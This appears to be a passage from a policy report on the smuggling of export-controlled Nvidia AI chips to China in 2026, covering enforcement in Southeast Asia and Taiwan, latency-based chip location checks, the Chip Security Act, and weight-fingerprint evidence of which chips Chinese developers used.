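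Prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, the company director Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November over 917 servers, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300. Prosecutors allege that Shi consented to offences by two companies in which he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, as much as the main American export offence. But prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to a supplier, so a smuggler whose supplier knew the truth might not be guilty of it.

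Singapore's government says it will not let companies use deception to get round other countries' controls, but that it has no duty to enforce controls that one country imposes alone. Its economy depends on being a neutral place to trade, and China is one of its largest partners. It also wants to keep its own access to American chips. In early 2025 it tried to correct the impression that it was a major destination for smuggled goods. Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore in its accounts, but ministers said only about 1% came from chips delivered there. International companies often pay for chips through a Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere.

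That also makes Singapore useful to smugglers, because a company there looks ordinary to an American seller. *Chinese CEO charged by US for illegal Nvidia shipments held director role* (Liang, 2026) reports that Shuwei Shao, the Chinese businessman charged in the Super Micro case, was for five years a director of a Singapore subsidiary of his Chinese company. Such directorships are legal, and thousands of foreign businesspeople hold them.

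### Malaysia and Taiwan

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore by changing its export rules. Since 14 July 2025, anyone sending American high-performance AI chips out of or through Malaysia has needed a permit and has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This gives customs officers legal grounds to stop a shipment to China even if nobody has lied to a supplier. But they still have to find the shipment, and an exporter may get past them by declaring AI servers as ordinary computers.

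The Malaysian state of Johor is one of the world's fastest-growing locations for data centres, and Malaysia's government wants to keep them. Some of their best customers are Chinese, and China is Malaysia's largest trading partner. Requiring a permit for chip exports suits these interests because it discourages smuggling but still lets operators rent chips to Chinese tenants. The US government wanted to limit those tenants too, and its November 2026 rule did so without waiting for Malaysia.

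Taiwan's interests are closer to Washington's, because China claims the island and Taiwan relies on American weapons. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply with strategic goods, and traders say it has tightened its controls further since. But the list cannot stop sales to an unlisted front company in Thailand. Taiwanese companies also build most of the world's AI servers, and if checks delay shipments, they could lose far more business than the smuggled servers bring in.

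### How a delayed reply bounds a chip's distance

American lawmakers have been looking for a method that depends less on foreign officials. The leading proposal is to time a chip's replies to servers in known places, often called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

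Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away, or 750 kilometres if the signal somehow travelled at the full speed of light. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

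A slow reply proves much less, because a delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in China or in Johor behind a congested network. The verifier has to set a cutoff that chips at their declared locations will nearly always meet, and a smuggler can exploit any extra time this allows. An accomplice near the landmark could forward the landmark's messages over a private fibre to a chip in China and return the signed replies. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allows about 100 kilometres of such a relay.

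One simulation tested the use of reply times to check the location of chips connected by 5G radio. On an ordinary 5G network, legitimate replies varied so much that the cutoff had to be 39 milliseconds above the fastest one, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 kilometres. A proposed design, which builds a radio into the chip's package and uses a more predictable kind of 5G, reduced the slack to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. That would be precise enough to rule out a relay between China and Singapore, but not between China and Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The simulation had one chip on an otherwise idle network, so the results might be worse in a real data centre.

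Location checks would also have gaps. A chip cannot respond to a check while it is packed in a crate, so a smuggler could divert it on the way to the data centre, although the lack of a response would eventually raise suspicion. A check could show that a server was still in Malaysia but not whether a Chinese company was renting it. The checks will not work on smuggled chips already in China unless their owners install the software.

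The checks are cheap compared with physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. They note that engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. BIS could use the results to decide where to send its few inspectors. This is probably the best argument for the idea, because the checks would be useful for that even if they could be fooled.

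### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, the same month that Senator Cotton introduced his version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Some accounts wrongly say the House passed it that month, but wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, which tracks the bill's progress, lists no vote by the full House.

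Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, senators planned to include it in a package of amendments with two other chip bills, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. Jensen Huang's troubles helped revive them, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chair, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

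The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. At that point, the bill still needed final votes and the president's signature. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

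The Chip Security Act, as approved by the House committee, would not force the Commerce Department to make chips report their location, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert who quotes the text at length. News reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate, but periodic audits could also count as the "chip security mechanism" that the department would have to require on exported chips. The department would have a year to impose that requirement, up from 180 days in the bill as introduced. Exporters would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be.

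Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could have time to move or replace its servers. The complaint is reasonable after the Super Micro case, though the Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its own rules. The committee's version also let the department take up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might not be required until about 2030.

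### Nvidia's software and the objections

Nvidia has developed its own location software, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It is meant to work first on Blackwell chips. Data centre operators can choose to install it as part of a service for managing their machines. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can also disable or remove it, so it can help an honest customer demonstrate compliance but will not catch a smuggler.

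The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's software makes it hard to argue that a basic check is infeasible. Cost is also a weak objection, since a few million dollars a year is a small expense for a company with quarterly revenue above $100 billion.

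Security is a better objection, because any new channel into a chip could contain flaws, and hackers who took over a landmark could falsify its results. A simple timing check adds relatively little risk, but some proposals go much further. In the system Rajaraman and colleagues designed, a chip stops computing when its permission expires and resumes only after it passes another location check. An operator could reasonably call that a kill switch, and an attacker who blocked the checks could shut down a data centre.

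Foreign customers may not trust American assurances that the checks will stay simple. Chinese regulators have already used the American tracking proposals to question the safety of Nvidia's chips, and governments friendlier to Washington may also dislike having their data centres report to an American company. Customers might switch if they had a good alternative, but they have few at present because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. Washington could therefore probably impose a modest check without losing many sales, though customers would be much less willing to accept a remote shutdown system.

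### Has enforcement reduced the flow or moved it?

Smugglers have changed routes and methods, but how much of this is a response to enforcement is less clear. BIS extended licence requirements to Vietnam and several dozen other countries in 2023. The largest alleged schemes since then ran through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where most buyers still needed no licence. When Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in 2025, the defendants allegedly turned to a Japanese company. These cases are consistent with smugglers moving to wherever checks are weakest, but investigators may also have found these routes because they were looking there.

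BIS closed the gap in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in November 2026, but smugglers could still send chips through India or buy more of them inside the United States, as in Operation Gatekeeper. These routes may be slower or more expensive, which would reduce the flow somewhat.

The black market's shortages and rising prices in 2026 may mean that fewer chips were being smuggled, but growing demand could also explain them. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips suggests that a great many were still getting through. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that June that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. This casts doubt on whether earlier enforcement worked, but it is little evidence of what has happened since the Super Micro arrests.

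Enforcement has probably made large shipments riskier and kept the flow below what it would otherwise have been, given how much buyers will now pay. It is still unknown whether fewer chips arrived in 2026 than in 2025. A comparison of Malaysian and Chinese customs records from before and after Malaysia's permit rule would help, but nobody appears to have published one.

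## What the informal supply has meant for Chinese AI developers

Several of China's best AI models of 2026 appear to have been trained on Nvidia chips that the United States does not let China buy. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two AI start-ups, said they had trained earlier models on H800s, which Chinese companies could once buy legally. Neither appears to have named the chips it used for its newest models, so most of what follows relies on technical analysis, American officials and press reports.

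| Developer | Likely hardware for its 2026 models | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Blackwells for training, allegedly smuggled; Huawei chips for some of the serving | Traces in the weights, a US official and anonymous sources for training; the company's own statements for serving |
| Moonshot | Blackwells, allegedly some of them in Thailand | Traces in the weights; a US official |
| Alibaba | Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell; rented chips in Southeast Asia | Traces in the weights; press investigations |
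| ByteDance | Rented B200s in Malaysia; about 10,000 licensed H200s | Press reports |
| Tencent | Hopper chips, including about 10,000 licensed H200s | Traces in the weights; press reports |

### Traces in the weights

A developer begins training by setting the model's weights to random numbers. A program generates these numbers from a starting number, or seed, and divides the job among the chip's cores, so the same seed gives a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals, which anyone can look for if the developer publishes the weights.

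In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that such a search had matched six models to Blackwell chips. Chinese companies had released all six since April, and earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a model from MiniMax matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and a model from Ant Group matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152 cores.

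The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so a few would match fairly well by luck. The best of *N* chance results lies roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average. The method also agreed with developers in all 24 cases where they had named their hardware.

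This is strong evidence that the companies had access to Blackwells, but it does not show where the chips were. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent Blackwells in Malaysia. The traces also date from the start of training, so a developer could have created the first weights on a few Blackwells and then trained on other chips, though it would have had little reason to.

### DeepSeek

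The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Smugglers had allegedly sent servers containing the chips to data centres in countries that could buy them, taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official partly confirmed this in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), saying that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

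DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia had earlier told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". The Super Micro indictment, which describes thousands of replica servers, has since made such smuggling seem more plausible.

The smuggling account fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. The Information's sources said smugglers prefer eight-chip servers to Nvidia's 72-chip racks because the servers are easier to move secretly. The B200 and B300 come in such servers, while Nvidia mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in the racks, which weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. DeepSeek may have trained V4-Pro, the larger model, on racks abroad, or smugglers may have brought some racks into China.

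DeepSeek has been more open about the chips it uses to run its models for users. It worked closely with Huawei before the V4 release and runs the model on Huawei's chips, though leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training, according to the South China Morning Post.

### Moonshot

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The traces in Kimi K3 match the GB200 or GB300, which fits the accusation. Kratsios said Moonshot had broken the export rules, which would be true if Moonshot or a subsidiary had bought the servers without a licence. But renting them from a Thai operator was generally lawful in July.

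Bloomberg later found financing documents for a smaller set of chips inside China. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), they describe an August deal in which Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). That is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the American rate. The servers' owner, a distributor of DJI drones, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

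Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and got no support from it. Super Micro said it did no business with them.

According to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* in Tom's Hardware, Moonshot has also looked for chips in Europe, mainly to run finished models, though it asked about training clusters too.

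### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The newest Alibaba and Tencent models that Unemployment Labs could read carry traces that match Hopper chips. The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same traces, so the match is little help in determining whether the companies had legal access to the chips. They could have used H800s acquired before November 2023, licensed H200s, or rented or smuggled H100s.

Alibaba also appears to have been a very large customer of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the American smuggling inquiry. Internal records reviewed by Reuters list $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total is nearly three times the value of Megaspeed's hardware imports up to November 2025, so some contracts may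 be more recent or never have led to deliveries. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records also include $3.6 billion in deposits from the Alibaba unit. Deposits this large could help American officials argue that Alibaba was the real buyer.

*The New York Times* has separately traced how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called this "groundless", according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three people said Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive, months before the 2022 controls, according to The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*. Nvidia says its policy is to comply with the rules.

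ByteDance does not publish the weights of its main Doubao models, so outsiders cannot check them for traces of the chips they were trained on. The best evidence of which chips ByteDance uses is its rental of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, far more than any Chinese developer is known to have smuggled.

Tencent used to disclose which chips it used. It said it had trained Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024, on H20s, which it could buy legally. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found that Tencent had also used A100s for an image model, and that a video-game project it had announced used eight H100s. Tencent may have bought the A100s before the controls.

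### Why training needs thousands of linked chips

Scattered chips are much better for running a finished model than for training a large one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and stores most of them in 4 bits each, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The weights therefore take up a little over 0.8 terabytes, and a server with eight B200s, which has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, can hold the whole model. A company with 20 such servers in 20 cities could send each user to whichever one was free.

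Training takes more memory than running a model because the chips also have to store how each weight should change. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, which would mean about 26 terabytes for V4-Pro, or the memory of 320 H100s. DeepSeek's methods need less than that, but still far more than one server has. At every step, each chip does its share of the work and exchanges results with the others before any can go on, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

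The number of calculations pushes the requirement into the thousands. Developers usually estimate it as

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model learns from. The model uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, so the run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of a 10²⁶ run. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro's run would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that Kimi K3's would have needed 2,000 to 3,000. These figures are rough, and the full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

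The 32 servers in Moonshot's disputed contract would contain 256 chips. Those chips could serve many users or train a smaller model, but training another K3 on them would take about two years.

Large clusters also benefit from the manufacturer's help. Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support that improved its R1 model on H800s, according to a letter from Representative John Moolenaar described in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). A company with smuggled chips cannot openly ask for such support, but DeepSeek has become less dependent on Nvidia's help. For V4, its engineers wrote software that lets chips calculate while they exchange data, and tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The software made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. With it, each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion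 operations per second, so a Huawei Ascend 950 would need about 160 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek can therefore use slower links, but the chips still have to share a network.

The argument about scattered chips applies much better to the shops in Shenzhen than to the whole black market. In the Super Micro case, the servers that allegedly reached China in about three weeks would have held around 15,000 chips, at least six times as many as V4-Pro probably needed. The several thousand Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly had would also have been enough. Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. That would buy about 11,000 chips at Unemployment Labs' price of $70,000 each, though the order does not show where they went. In late November, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported Blackwell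 racks in a Chinese data centre.

### What developers say about shortage

When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in large numbers, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. A month later, it made a 75% cut to Pro's price permanent. It may have found more chips or accepted a lower profit to win customers.

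In August DeepSeek introduced peak and off-peak prices, with off-peak use at half the peak rate, according to a company notice (DeepSeek, 2026). Electricity companies use similar pricing to shift demand away from busy hours. The change suggests that DeepSeek still had too few chips for part of the day.

The chip shortage also affects the quality of the models. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. V4-Pro narrowed that gap but still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge.

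The larger companies are also short of computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while American laboratories could put far more into research. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because AI chips were in short supply. By mid-2026, Alibaba and Tencent were willing to pay "almost any price" for AI servers, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026).

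A developer can save its Nvidia chips for training by serving users on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this takes extra engineering. Ascend's serving software rewrites large parts of the standard program and only partly matches the features available on Nvidia chips, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

Some training has also moved to other chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using a large Ascend system to post-train DeepSeek's V4 models, which means refining them after their initial training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips that are not GPUs, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia traces in the model's weights. This shows that a Chinese developer can train a large model without Nvidia, but others may not all be able to do the same because, according to TrendForce, production is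 still the main bottleneck for Chinese chips.

### The gaps in models and compute

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best American models. American companies have released stronger models since, but Chinese developers have also made progress. By July, Kimi K3 was drawing attention for approaching the leading American systems with comparatively little compute, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). As of December, the best Chinese models are probably still some months behind.

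The compute gap is much larger. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15%. Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and it counts computers by location, so China's share excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China had roughly 1.9 million, or 8% to 9%, and would have had 5% to 6% without the smuggled chips. If the American share was still 75%, the United States had nearly nine times as much compute as China.

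Chinese models can trail American ones by only months despite a ninefold gap in compute because the final training run uses only a small part of a country's chips. The best estimate of the chips used to train Kimi K3 goes up to 3,000 Blackwells, equivalent to about 7,000 H100s. The American developer xAI already had 200,000 chips in its Colossus computer in March 2025. American companies use the rest of their compute advantage to run experiments, build larger models and serve many more users, and comparing the best released models only partly captures these uses.

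Chinese developers may also benefit indirectly from American compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to build K3, and the official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek had probably distilled several American models. If so, distillation, rather than smuggled chips or efficient training, explains part of the small gap.

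### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that hardware controls were futile because Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips, and better software let them train strong models on the chips they could buy legally. Their main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its rated speed is only about 15% of the H100's. If anything, the lower figure makes Tencent's achievement more impressive.

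Others think the controls still constrain Chinese developers because smuggled chips are too few, too expensive and too hard to use. Saif Khan, a former White House official under President Biden, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells "underscores their massive shortfall of domestically produced AI chips".

| | If leaks and efficiency defeat the controls | If the controls still bind | What has happened |
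|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | Catch up with American ones | Stay behind | Behind by months |
| Price of restricted chips in China | Close to the American price | Far above it | Several times the American price by late 2026 |
| Chips for new models | Whatever is legal and available | Restricted chips, if developers can get them | Blackwells at four companies, Hopper chips at several others |
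| A new American rule | Developers find another supplier | Developers lose capacity | Moonshot dropped a large rental |

The prices Chinese developers pay and the chips they choose count against the claim that software can replace hardware. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all began using Blackwells for new models in 2026, even though they had capable Hopper chips and some of the world's best engineers. American developers can also copy the efficient methods that DeepSeek publishes and apply them to many more chips.

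The claim about leaks has held up much better. Unemployment Labs' best estimates for five of the Blackwell-trained models total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or roughly 15,000 to 21,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2% to 3% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. Even at the top of every range, the share would be about 9%. To prevent training runs of this size, the United States would have to stop nearly all smuggling and most renting, and no enforcement effort so far has come close to doing that.

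Whether the controls have failed depends on what they were for. They have not kept China from training models close to the best American ones, which is a serious failure if the aim was to keep a capable model from the Chinese military. But they have limited how many such models Chinese companies can train and how many people they can serve, and made both more expensive. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers might have matched or overtaken American ones, so the small gap in quality does not prove that the controls had no effect.

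Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, should be a good test of Washington's new rule on large chip rentals. K4 would be significantly larger than K3, and Moonshot was seeking more Blackwells for it in July, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In November, days after Washington announced the rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $70,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 2,100 chips, roughly as many as K3 needed, and a rental could have covered more. If K4 comes out in 2027 at the planned size and with Blackwell traces in its weights, Moonshot will have found another source of the chips. A long delay or a much smaller model would suggest that the rule had worked.
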